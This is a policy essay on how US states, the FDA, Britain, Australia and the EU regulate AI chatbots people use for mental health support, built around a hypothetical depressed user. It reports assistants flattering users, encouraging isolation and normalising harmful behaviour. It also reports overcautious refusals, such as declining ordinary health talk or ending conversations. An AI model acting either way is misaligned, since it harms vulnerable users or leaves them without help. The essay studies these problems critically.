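Even if a companion law covered Ruth's assistant, the company could have a protocol, post it on its website, and run a detector that misses what Ruth wrote. Her remark that her sister would have an easier autumn without her doesn't explicitly express suicidal thoughts. The basic duty is to operate a protocol, and a regulator can check that more easily than whether the protocol finds people in danger or gets them to a human.

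Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further, requiring procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practice to decide what further help the AI gives someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. This addresses a weakness of showing a single banner, but the extra step begins only after the system has recognised the danger once. Several states' protocols also cover problems other than suicide, such as eating disorders, severe emotional crises and violence towards others.

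Legislators usually make the protocol a condition of offering the chatbot in the state. That could be a stronger threat than a modest fine, because a large AI company might treat a $5,000 penalty as a business cost but wouldn't want to lose access to California. However, the condition doesn't specify how many missed warnings would make a protocol inadequate.

Notices that a chatbot is AI are easier to enforce but probably less useful. New York requires one at the start and at least every three hours of continued use. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything they measured.

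### Stricter rules for minors

Ten of the twelve companion laws give minors extra protection, according to Tobey and colleagues. Operators generally have to take reasonable steps to block sexual content, avoid features, such as rewards, that keep children talking, and prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. They must also give parents tools to manage privacy and screen time. In most of these states, the rules apply once a company knows or should know that a user is a child. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to try to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only when it is proportionate to the risk of sexual content.

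Connecticut instead bars a company from offering a companion bot to a minor if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions. Because the general definition covers any bot that simulates human conversation, and the test is what the bot can foreseeably do with a child, a company would find it hard to avoid the law by arguing that its assistant was never meant as therapy.

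A company could respond by limiting what its assistant discusses with teenagers, or it could take the simpler step of shutting them out. Some teenagers have no other outlet, so Connecticut is taking a larger risk than states that require only a crisis referral.

New York's original law was one of the two without extra duties towards minors. In October 2026 the state enacted restrictions on companion chatbots that the Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) calls farther-reaching. The new rules concern how chatbots behave with children, so they wouldn't protect Ruth, who is 41.

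### California's vetoed therapy bill

California nearly joined the states that require a licensed professional. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The California Psychological Association, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists and the California Behavioral Health Association sponsored the bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), written in May about the April version, recommended supporting the bill if its author amended it.

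In September, Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* that Padilla wanted to let AI handle administrative work and support clinicians but prevent it from practising psychotherapy. The governor later vetoed Padilla's bill (Moen).

The sponsors knew what can go wrong in therapy and also had a commercial interest in who may offer it. The same can be true of any profession that asks for a licensing rule. Keeping out dangerous products helps patients, but they lose if the rule also keeps out useful ones while therapists remain scarce.

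The veto probably changed little for users of general assistants. SB 903's reach depended on whether someone was offering psychotherapy, so the maker of Ruth's assistant could have made much the same argument as in Illinois. California still has its companion law, and since January 2026 another law has barred AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

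Congress has not passed rules for therapy or companion chatbots. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to remind all users that they are not human. The bill defines a companion partly by whether the chatbot's design encourages emotional or therapeutic interaction. The maker of a general assistant could dispute that its product is designed to do so, as it could in New York.

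Other federal proposals would limit states' power to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft legislation overriding state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, except those on child safety.

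An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. But if Congress adopted that plan, the rules protecting teenagers from companion chatbots would be more likely to survive than those protecting adults. NPR reports that another White House announcement, in June 2026, opposed "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. Companies that operate nationally can fairly complain about a dozen different definitions of a companion. A single federal definition would solve that problem, but if it replaced state law and used the word "designed", it could remove Ruth's best argument in California.

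### Enforcement and early effects

The best-known action against a chatbot for posing as a professional relied on an older law. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules* describes Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie, a chatbot that falsely claimed to be a psychiatrist, as the first known case in which a state medical licensing authority used its professional practice law against an AI platform for a chatbot's conduct. New statutes add more where they cover conduct that older laws miss, such as using a person's disclosures to target advertising.

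Companies reacted to the Illinois Act within weeks. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the maker of Ash, the purpose-built chatbot in *Beyond Simulations*, had blocked new users in Illinois. The company complained to them that the law had banned products like Ash and left general chatbots free to cause harm. Another company, Earkick, changed its chatbot's description from an AI counsellor to a chatbot for self-care.

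Earkick's new label could make a real difference if it stops people from expecting treatment. But it doesn't make the chatbot's replies any safer, and people who already rely on the chatbot may not notice it.

The complaint from Ash's maker has some support. *Beyond Simulations* found that the chatbot gave potentially harmful replies about suicide and self-harm far less often than three OpenAI models did. People in Illinois who couldn't use Ash and turned to ChatGPT may therefore have ended up with a riskier product. However, the comparison doesn't show that Ash treats depression well, and some people who couldn't use Ash may have found a human therapist, gone without help, or never been at risk.

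Researchers could compare how people in distress in Illinois and in neighbouring states used purpose-built chatbots, general assistants and human care before and after August 2025. If use of general assistants rose faster in Illinois while visits to therapists stayed the same, the Act would have moved people from products it could regulate to products it probably doesn't cover.

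## When does a chatbot count as a medical device, and why do general assistants usually escape?

Ash's maker blocked new users in Illinois while general assistants stayed available there, mainly because of what each company said its product was for. Medical device law is much older than the state chatbot laws but depends on much the same thing. In most countries, software becomes a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent or treat an illness, and regulators infer that intention largely from the maker's claims. Makers often have to show that a device is safe and beneficial before they can sell it. The company behind Ruth's assistant has never claimed that the assistant treats an illness, so the company doesn't need a device regulator's permission to offer it to her.

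### One model, two descriptions

Suppose a company rents a language model and builds an app called Stillwater, which it advertises in the app store as an app that "helps you unwind, manage everyday stress and sleep better." The company then releases Stillwater Plus, with the same model, instructions and screens, but advertises it as an app that "helps treat generalised anxiety disorder." Both apps would answer a given message in the same way.

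In the United States, only Stillwater Plus would normally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency's policy on low-risk health products, treats claims about relaxation, stress and sleep as wellness claims, but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. A company may still mention a condition if it says only that a healthy habit "may help living well with" it. One of the policy's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise for people with anxiety.

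Regulators have good reasons to start from the maker's claims. They can read the claims before anyone gets hurt, the company knows in advance which rules it must follow, and whoever promises a treatment has to show that it works. This approach also avoids treating a general product as a medical device just because someone could use it as one.

In the US, FDA rules allow the agency to infer a maker's intention from a product's design and distribution as well as from the maker's wording. The wellness policy excludes products that offer treatment guidance or refer to specific diseases. General assistants do both when asked, so they might well not qualify under the policy if they needed to. They usually don't need to, because their makers offer them for almost any purpose and don't claim a medical one.

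### Is a wellness chatbot low risk?

A wellness product must also be low risk. Under the FDA policy, a product fails this test if it is invasive, if a surgeon has to implant it, or if it uses technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. The policy's examples of products that are too risky include tanning lamps and a brain stimulator sold to improve memory. None of the examples is a chatbot, although a chatbot's bad answer to a suicidal person could do more harm than a tanning lamp.

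People disagreed about this when the FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2025. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Thomas Hull, from the company that makes Ash, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots could stay in the low-risk category. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, thought the line between wellness tools and mental health devices was flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Ruth's conversations support Zuckerman's argument, because she talks about sleep, a standard wellness topic, on the same nights as her feeling that she is a burden.

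The meeting's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that it would concentrate on medical devices and not on widely available AI tools, so products like Ruth's assistant weren't its focus. The FDA asked its advisers to consider an imaginary prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The advisers thought it could shorten waits, but they wanted trials with a tougher comparison than a waiting list, and figures on how often the chatbot missed signs of danger.

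The agency then asked about versions sold without a prescription, including one that would diagnose and treat depression by itself. The advisers considered these much riskier. A sound diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts, and the advisers didn't believe current AI could do this reliably. Yet anyone can already describe their symptoms to a general assistant, ask what is wrong and follow its advice, with no clinician involved.

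### What the FDA has done since

As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. The agency has cleared other mental health software, including a prescription phone app that adults with schizophrenia use alongside outpatient care (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*). Mental health software can therefore be cleared, at least when it has a defined condition to treat, trial results and a clinician in charge.

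The FDA has also begun letting a few companies offer unauthorised devices while they collect evidence. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may choose not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, for clinician-supervised devices that treat certain conditions, such as depression and anxiety. The devices must be part of a new Medicare payment scheme, and the FDA expects their makers to apply for authorisation later.

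One early participant, Limbic, offers 20-minute telephone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with an AI voice as the therapist. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The pilot may show how well this supervision works with many patients, but not how people like Ruth fare without it.

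In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the paper's list of risks includes uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use and device makers' limited view into other companies' models that they use. Stillwater Plus would have both problems. But FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy.

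The FDA then received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the agency not to apply the word "device" to software that doesn't meet the legal definition. Companies would probably make the same argument in court if the FDA tried to regulate general assistants as devices.

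### Britain, Australia and the European Union

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, looks at the intended purpose of mental health software and its functionality, meaning how it works (*Digital mental health technology*, 2025). When the MHRA announced this guidance, it explained that products that diagnose, prevent or treat conditions "using complex software" have to meet device standards. An electronic leaflet about panic attacks might be too simple to count as a device. Ruth's assistant is complex enough, but it has no stated medical purpose.

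British policy is still developing. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on AI in healthcare (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). On 23 November the regulator, the MHRA, announced a sandbox for trying out ways to evaluate and regulate the safety of new products (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026).

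Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration also starts from what the supplier intends a product to do, which it judges from labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents. In 2021, Australia exempted some digital mental health tools from device regulation if they followed established clinical guidelines and showed users which ones. This gave companies a reason to base their products on evidence, but a general assistant can avoid device regulation without following any guideline, as long as its supplier makes no medical claim.

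The EU's Medical Device Regulation is the most explicit. Its preamble states that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. Under earlier rules, a competitor argued that a system for recording electrical activity in the brain needed certification as a medical device. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2012 because the maker had not intended the system for medical use. Under that reasoning, how well Ruth's assistant imitates a therapist matters little to whether it is a medical device.

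### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, a separate EU law, classes an AI medical device as "high-risk" if device law requires it to have outside certification. The maker of a high-risk device must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act therefore takes account of how people use a product, but these duties apply only once the product's intended purpose has made it high-risk.

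A business can bring a general assistant into the high-risk category by changing the assistant's purpose. A clinic that offered one as a treatment for depression, for example, could take on the legal duties of a provider. Ruth can't change her assistant's legal category by using it as a therapist at home.

| AI Act duty | Does it reach general assistants? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
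| Not to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm | Yes | In force since February 2025 |
| Document the model and have a copyright policy | Yes, through the model's maker | In force since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | Only the most powerful models | Same dates |
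| Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | Yes | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment | Only when someone offers an assistant for such a use | Delayed to December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI medical devices | Not while the assistant has no medical purpose | Delayed to August 2028 |

The ban on manipulation could help some users, because it covers a system's effects as well as its maker's aims. It protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Severe depression might count as a disability, but grief or loneliness alone probably wouldn't. A regulator would have to show that an assistant's flattery was a manipulative technique or exploited such a vulnerability, and that it caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

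The duty to report serious incidents may matter more. These include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to. If a user died by suicide and evidence linked the death to the assistant, the maker of a very powerful model might have to report it to the European Commission. But the company would usually be the first to decide whether such a link existed, and it would have reasons to doubt it.

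### What it costs to admit to offering care

Stillwater Plus, whose maker openly promises to treat people, needs evidence that it works, a quality system and a way to report injuries. It may also need permission for major changes, although the FDA can approve a plan for future updates in advance. Stillwater needs none of this, and neither does a general assistant with a thousand times as many distressed users, so the maker of Stillwater Plus faces the highest costs of the three.

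According to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), most companies had to choose between seeking FDA approval and "staying relevant". New consumer chatbots appear every week, while a company seeking approval may spend a long time on the agency's safety requirements.

Woebot's maker withdrew the app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. She also cited the arrival of large language models, which she said the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate. Woebot had relied mostly on scripted replies, so switching to these models could have made authorisation harder.

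The closure fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because Darcy was explaining her own company's failure and outsiders can't tell how much the FDA contributed. Woebot could probably have kept offering a wellness app without authorisation. But it also wanted to sell a treatment, and in 2021 the FDA had given its postpartum depression programme a designation meant to speed up review. A free wellness app still needs income, and by 2025 ChatGPT offered more fluent conversation for free.

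Authorisation might have solved the income problem. Bradley Karlin, who works for a federal health research agency, told the FDA's advisers that insurers tended to cover cleared prescription products but did not yet cover chatbots that work without a clinician. A small company therefore had to pay for trials years before insurers might pay for the product. Woebot's closure is better evidence of that difficulty than it is evidence that the FDA's rules are too strict.

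Some companies, such as Limbic, openly say they offer care. Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified in Britain as a Class IIa, or medium-risk, medical device. To join the US pilot, it submitted more than 100 pages of documents and nine peer-reviewed studies, and it set up its own medical group to treat Medicare patients. In return it gets access to a paying market. That access is attractive to a specialist company, but the maker of a general assistant has less reason to seek it because it already has users and their subscription fees.

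Authorisation could also protect a company in court. Michael Abrams, of the campaign group Public Citizen, warned the advisers that this could make it harder for injured people to get compensation. Federal law already blocks many state injury claims over devices that pass the FDA's most demanding review. Chatbots might go through an easier review that offers companies less protection, so the legal benefit is uncertain.

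### Could the law go by use instead?

A different test would depend on how people use a product, or how its maker should expect them to use it. The FDA used similar reasoning in 1996 to claim authority over cigarettes, even though the tobacco companies had made no medical claims. It argued that cigarettes delivered a drug, partly because most smokers were addicted to nicotine and the companies knew it. The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's authority over tobacco in 2000, without deciding whether foreseeable use could prove a maker's intention.

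In a 1980 case about cigarettes, a federal appeals court held that, without claims from the maker, consumers would have to use a product "nearly exclusively" for a medical purpose before a court could infer that the maker intended that use. Ruth's assistant wouldn't come close to meeting that standard. Anthropic classed only 2.9% of its conversations as emotional, and many of those had nothing to do with illness.

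Legislators could set a different threshold, but a percentage of conversations would be a poor choice. A 20% threshold would miss every assistant with figures like Anthropic's and catch a companion chatbot with a few thousand lonely users. A threshold of one million weekly users who seek mental health support would miss that companion chatbot but catch an assistant with 900 million users if only one in 900 of them used it this way.

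The best measure is probably the number of people who keep coming back. A regulator might count users who discuss their own distress on at least eight days a month for three months in a row. That would include Ruth and exclude someone who asked about panic attacks once. This measure is closer to what "de facto care" means, although the eight-day threshold is arbitrary and some people come to rely on an assistant within a week.

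Companies could produce the count with the same kind of classifier they use to detect danger. The regulator would have to define what counts as discussing distress. It would also need an independent auditor to check samples without taking private conversations out of the company. If counting were voluntary, a company could stay below the threshold by not counting, so it would have to be mandatory for every assistant above a certain size. Even then, a company could lower its number by having its assistant refuse to discuss distress, which would leave some users with nobody to talk to.

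A test of foreseeable use would avoid the counting, but it would easily cover general assistants and almost anything else that people use in private. Search engines show crisis numbers because their makers know that suicidal people use them. Someone in distress may also confide in a diary app or a video game character, and few people would want either to need approval as a medical device.

The law could solve part of this problem by covering only software that composes personal replies, remembers or continues a conversation, and has many users who return for emotional support. This would exclude a plain page of search results. It might include a search engine's chat mode, but that mode would be doing the same thing as Ruth's assistant. A friend-like chatbot would count if enough people relied on it, whether or not its maker mentioned health.

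These conditions don't settle what happens after a product qualifies as a medical device. If general assistants suddenly became medical devices, companies might have to withdraw them until regulators approved them. The FDA can sometimes review one function of a product without reviewing the rest, but that may be hard with a general assistant, where personal and practical topics mix. Ruth, for example, mentioned her sister's easier autumn while asking for help with a rota. It is also unclear what a trial would test, because device makers have to name the condition their product treats, and the maker of Ruth's assistant hasn't named one.

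The Supreme Court faced a similar problem with cigarettes. It reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, which Congress had plainly not intended. In 2009 Congress gave the agency separate powers over tobacco, with rules written for products that millions of people already used. Legislators could do the same for general assistants, and use the number of returning users to decide which companies must follow the rules.

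## How should safety duties shift as people come to rely on assistants?

A regulator could use a count of returning users to identify which assistants need special rules, but would still have to decide what those rules should require and how much of the safety work belongs to someone other than the AI company. People who disagree about these questions often start from different ideas of what makes anyone responsible for a danger.

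### Why anyone should have a duty

The most familiar reason to hold someone responsible for a risk is that they caused it. Ruth's assistant didn't cause her separation or her wait for therapy, so its maker isn't responsible for her depression as a whole. But the assistant praised her for no longer ringing her sister, and its maker should be held responsible for whatever that added to her isolation.

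A company can also be responsible because it could foresee the danger. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation. Vecchione and colleagues report that the company later admitted it had not treated excessive validation as a reason to delay the launch. Any large AI company can now foresee that flattery will harm some users, but it is harder to foresee that Ruth will be one of them. In March her doctor was best placed to do so, but by July the company's records contained far more about her state of mind than the doctor's did.

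The company controls almost all of the design. The people Vecchione and colleagues studied had no say when a company changed a model they relied on, and one said an update had "lobotomized" the romantic companion he had spent months creating. The company also profits from subscriptions, though a heavy user with a free account may cost it money. Governments can gain too, if people who would have pressed for a therapist settle for a chatbot.

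The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If a million people each spent ten minutes writing instructions to stop their assistants flattering them, it would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work, and many would have to do it again when the flattery returned. The company could change the model once for everyone. But Ruth's sister can knock on her door at midnight, which the company can't do, so Calabresi's test gives different tasks to different people.

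Inviting people's trust usually creates a greater duty to them than merely receiving it. Makers of general assistants don't advertise therapy, but their assistants' replies can still encourage reliance. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the chatbot behaviours most closely linked to reliance were acting like a therapist, promising confidentiality and encouraging the person to keep talking. The correlations were modest (0.24 to 0.33), and people who already relied on a chatbot may have prompted such replies. Still, the company decides whether its assistant encourages people to keep talking by ending every answer with a question.

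A government's responsibility for care doesn't depend on its having caused anything. Where a state has promised its residents health care, as in England, someone like Ruth has a claim to treatment whether or not she uses a chatbot. That claim is weaker in the United States, which has made no such promise to everyone. AI companies haven't made one either, and it would be odd to expect them to supply therapists just because people in distress use their products.

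Some of these reasons grow stronger as Ruth uses the assistant more. In March the company can foresee only that some users will be distressed. By July it has four months of her messages, and the assistant has encouraged her trust and perhaps helped to isolate her. The government's responsibility for the waiting list hasn't changed. This is an argument for giving the company more duties as reliance grows, without taking any away from the government.

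### Four positions

Some people would hold AI companies to a professional standard once their assistants do a professional's work, because someone who confides in an assistant is as exposed as a therapist's client and should have as much protection. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* points out that therapists who gave the kind of advice some chatbots give would probably violate their duty to the patient and risk a malpractice suit.

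KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) argues that a duty to report dangerous users would not be enough. Clinicians who decide whether to report someone must also protect privacy, act in the patient's interest and obtain informed consent. According to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), OpenAI's founder has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the confidentiality of therapy. If AI companies want some of a professional's privileges, it seems fair to ask them to accept a professional's duties too.

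Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, proposes a narrower duty that would require a company to protect or warn when its systems flagged a serious danger, which might include danger to the user. Lior suggests that adults could name an emergency contact for this purpose. The duty would do little for Ruth until someone or something recognised that she was in danger.

A bill before the New York State Senate (2025) goes much further. It would make the business that runs a chatbot liable for "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional could lawfully give (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Telling users that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. But the bill excludes developers that merely license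 their technology to others. If a small app licensed a large company's model, the app's owner would be liable rather than the company that trained the model, even though that company had more control over the replies.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The same difficulty arises in mental health. A psychologist or a magazine could suggest that Ruth get up at the same time every day, so a cautious company might prefer its assistant to say nothing about sleep.

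Vecchione and colleagues instead propose design duties that don't require anyone to treat the assistant as a clinician. These include stopping points that users can set, less prompting as a conversation becomes long or repetitive, and limits on repeatedly going over the same distress. Companies would also have to treat flattery as a safety failure. These duties would help people whom no detector flags, and they apply to things the company already controls.

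Users might not miss the flattery much. Respondents to the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rated honesty about its limits highest and warmth lowest among seven qualities they wanted in an assistant's emotional support. But what people say they want may differ from what keeps them coming back. The new stopping points also need testing, because an assistant that winds down at midnight may help one person sleep but leave another alone at the worst time. Design duties also would not make anyone responsible for treating Ruth.

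Supporters of bans on AI therapy think a human should always have that responsibility. Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois department that enforces the state's ban, said residents deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). Linda Michaels, chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, welcomed the law as a way to ensure that people who need therapy get it. Cities 92.9 reports that the state's social workers' association also supported the law.

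Their case is strongest when the ban comes with money for human care. Patients would then know who was responsible for their treatment, and governments couldn't use a cheap substitute as a reason not to hire therapists. Many Americans share the unease about chatbots. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, in which more respondents thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than thought chatbots help them.

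But the Illinois Act provides no money for more therapists, so it can't by itself do what Michaels hopes. R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* objects that an unlicensed life coach in Illinois can guide a client through a chatbot session while a psychologist can't. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that participants in a June 2026 workshop on mental health AI also worried that such laws may push people towards general assistants.

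Those who want light duties focus on people who have nobody else to talk to. Barkley, who works for the Abundance Institute, writes in *When AI therapy helps* that an AI therapist helped him through a period when he couldn't see a human counsellor. He prefers Utah's disclosure rules to a ban, which would hurt rural and uninsured people most. The James Madison Institute makes a similar case in Florida, where it counts seven million people living in areas short of mental health care.

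Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* draws on an essay by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh to argue that liability gives companies the wrong incentives. If a company risks a lawsuit whenever a conversation precedes a death, its safest course is to show a crisis number at the first hint of sadness or end the conversation. Miers and Yeh want legal protection for companies that try to help. The article accepts that chatbots shouldn't pose as licensed therapists, so its position would still leave companies with some duties.

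### Is an assistant better than nothing?

The case for light safety duties holds only if many users would otherwise have no help, assistants do these users some good, and stricter rules would take that help away.

Varadarajan and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt the first claim. Of the respondents, 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, and only 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year. For 49.0%, the main reason for using AI was social, such as not wanting to burden someone, while 18.8% cited cost or another barrier to care. The survey probably overstates how many users have care, because having received treatment was one way to qualify for it. Some respondents also lacked personal support, since 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to.

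In other places, people have almost no alternative to an assistant. Refoua and colleagues cite an estimate that Kenya has about 100 psychiatrists for 50 million people. In Britain, people may go without care for a while. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use AI, gives a median of 45 days between a referral and the second contact with a service. It describes their use of ChatGPT during such waits as rational, which seems right. But the study included only people who already used AI, so it leaves out those who tried an assistant and gave up, or decided against trying one.

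Trials suggest that assistants have a modest average benefit, but some users may face greater risks than others. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits. But 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts had seen a chatbot normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief, compared with 44.1% of those without. Among the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, the figure was 90.5%.

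How often people used AI for support didn't explain the difference. People in more danger may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly, or they may remember bad replies better. Either way, they can get as much comfort as other users while facing a larger risk.

Techdirt cites a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. Those reports deserve attention, but like reports of harm, they lack a comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot.

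Some strict rules, such as bans, can leave people without help, but a rule against flattery only makes the assistant flatter less. Pearson (2026), in *Patients Use AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, also compares AI with the care people actually get, which for many is none, yet Pearson, who works for a group that assesses health technology, still wants clinical standards and a route to human help. That AI is better than nothing is therefore a good argument against some bans, but it doesn't show that safety duties should be light.

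Barkley is right that uninsured people would lose most from a ban, but that argument can also excuse bad products for poor people. A lack of alternatives is a reason to keep a service available, but not to let it be unsafe. Uninsured people need oversight more than most and would gain most from a decent minimum standard, because they can't go elsewhere. Yet people with severe mental illness, young people and people in the welfare system have little voice in the policy debate, according to Stanford HAI.

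Cheap AI support may also relieve governments of pressure to fund services. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* warns that private exchanges with chatbots could narrow people's expectations of who must provide care. This is a prediction, and governments left large gaps in care long before ChatGPT. A health service could guard against this effect by reporting how many people are waiting to see a human and never counting chatbot use as treatment.

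### Do assistants turn people away?

The best evidence on refusals comes from Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*. They surveyed 32 people who used AI for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the 32 users had met a refusal. One was talking about how alcohol affected him as he aged when the assistant said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor.

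Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. People expected refusals to do more harm in the first few hours than in the long run. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly share bad experiences, so ordinary refusals might have scored better.

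Attitudes depended partly on what other help people had. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later thought it had been right. A disabled woman said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad", and she avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared the police might come. These are two of only six users interviewed, so they illustrate the worry about people without alternatives but can't show how common it is.

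The study does not show that liability causes refusals. Assistants were already turning people away when the survey took place in August 2025, before the companion laws in New York and California took effect. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but so may ordinary content rules. Researchers could test this by sending the same messages from states with and without such laws, before and after a law takes effect.

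A crisis referral can also be a way to end a difficult conversation. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89.1% of respondents had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but those suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were linked with respondents contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). This may be because chatbots suggested friends more often to people who had mentioned them, but companies still have good reason to test both kinds of suggestion.

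A law that counts only harmful replies gives companies a reason to refuse too much, while counting only refusals would encourage them to let harmful replies through. A regulator could require companies to measure both, including how often an assistant ends a conversation after someone mentions distress. People in Tang's study suggested that an assistant could set limits without abandoning the user by asking what the person meant before refusing, or by blaming its own limitations instead of implying that the person had done something wrong.

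### Comparing the proposals

Most tests examine one conversation at a time, but Vecchione and colleagues want evaluators to examine all of a person's conversations with an assistant over time. In Ruth's case, that would mean simulating the four months from March to July and checking whether the assistant agreed more readily at the end than at the start. They also want public funding for outside evaluations and want independent researchers to have access to real conversations. Stanford HAI's workshop reached a similar conclusion about data, since regulators can't justify or enforce a limit on flattery without knowing how often it happens and to whom.

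Such access would let more people read private conversations. Vecchione and colleagues would therefore limit it strictly, and bar companies from using emotional disclosures for advertising or training unless the user consents and can later withdraw that consent. Simulations avoid the privacy problem but can't show how a real person changes over four months, so evaluators will probably need both simulations and access to real conversations.

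The same researchers want companies to report incidents to state attorneys general, along with early signs of dependency, detection errors and the time it takes to reach a human. The number of missed cases would be the hardest to measure. At the rates in the earlier detector example, reviewers who read the conversations of 10,000 users would find only one or two misses. Reviewers could instead read conversations that almost triggered the detector, which would take less work, but they might miss remarks as indirect as Ruth's.

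Companies have a reason to report as little as they can to attorneys general, who also sue them. American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. AI companies are too few to stay anonymous for long, but a separate safety body could still collect reports of near misses, leaving attorneys general to investigate deaths and serious injuries.

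In a policy brief on the Stanford University website, William Agnew and three colleagues call for trusted outside evaluators and for companies to give auditors access to their models. Outsiders could then check claims that the public now has to take on trust. Audits would work better if a regulator chose the auditor, because a company that picks and pays its own can drop one it finds too strict.

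They also want separate designations for therapeutic products and general-purpose models. That would help someone choosing an app, but it would help Ruth less, because she discusses both a rota and her separation with her assistant in one conversation. Separate categories could even protect the maker of a general assistant, who could cite the label as proof of owing her nothing. Stanford HAI's suggestion could avoid this by setting baseline safety expectations for every product and adding rules for particular kinds.

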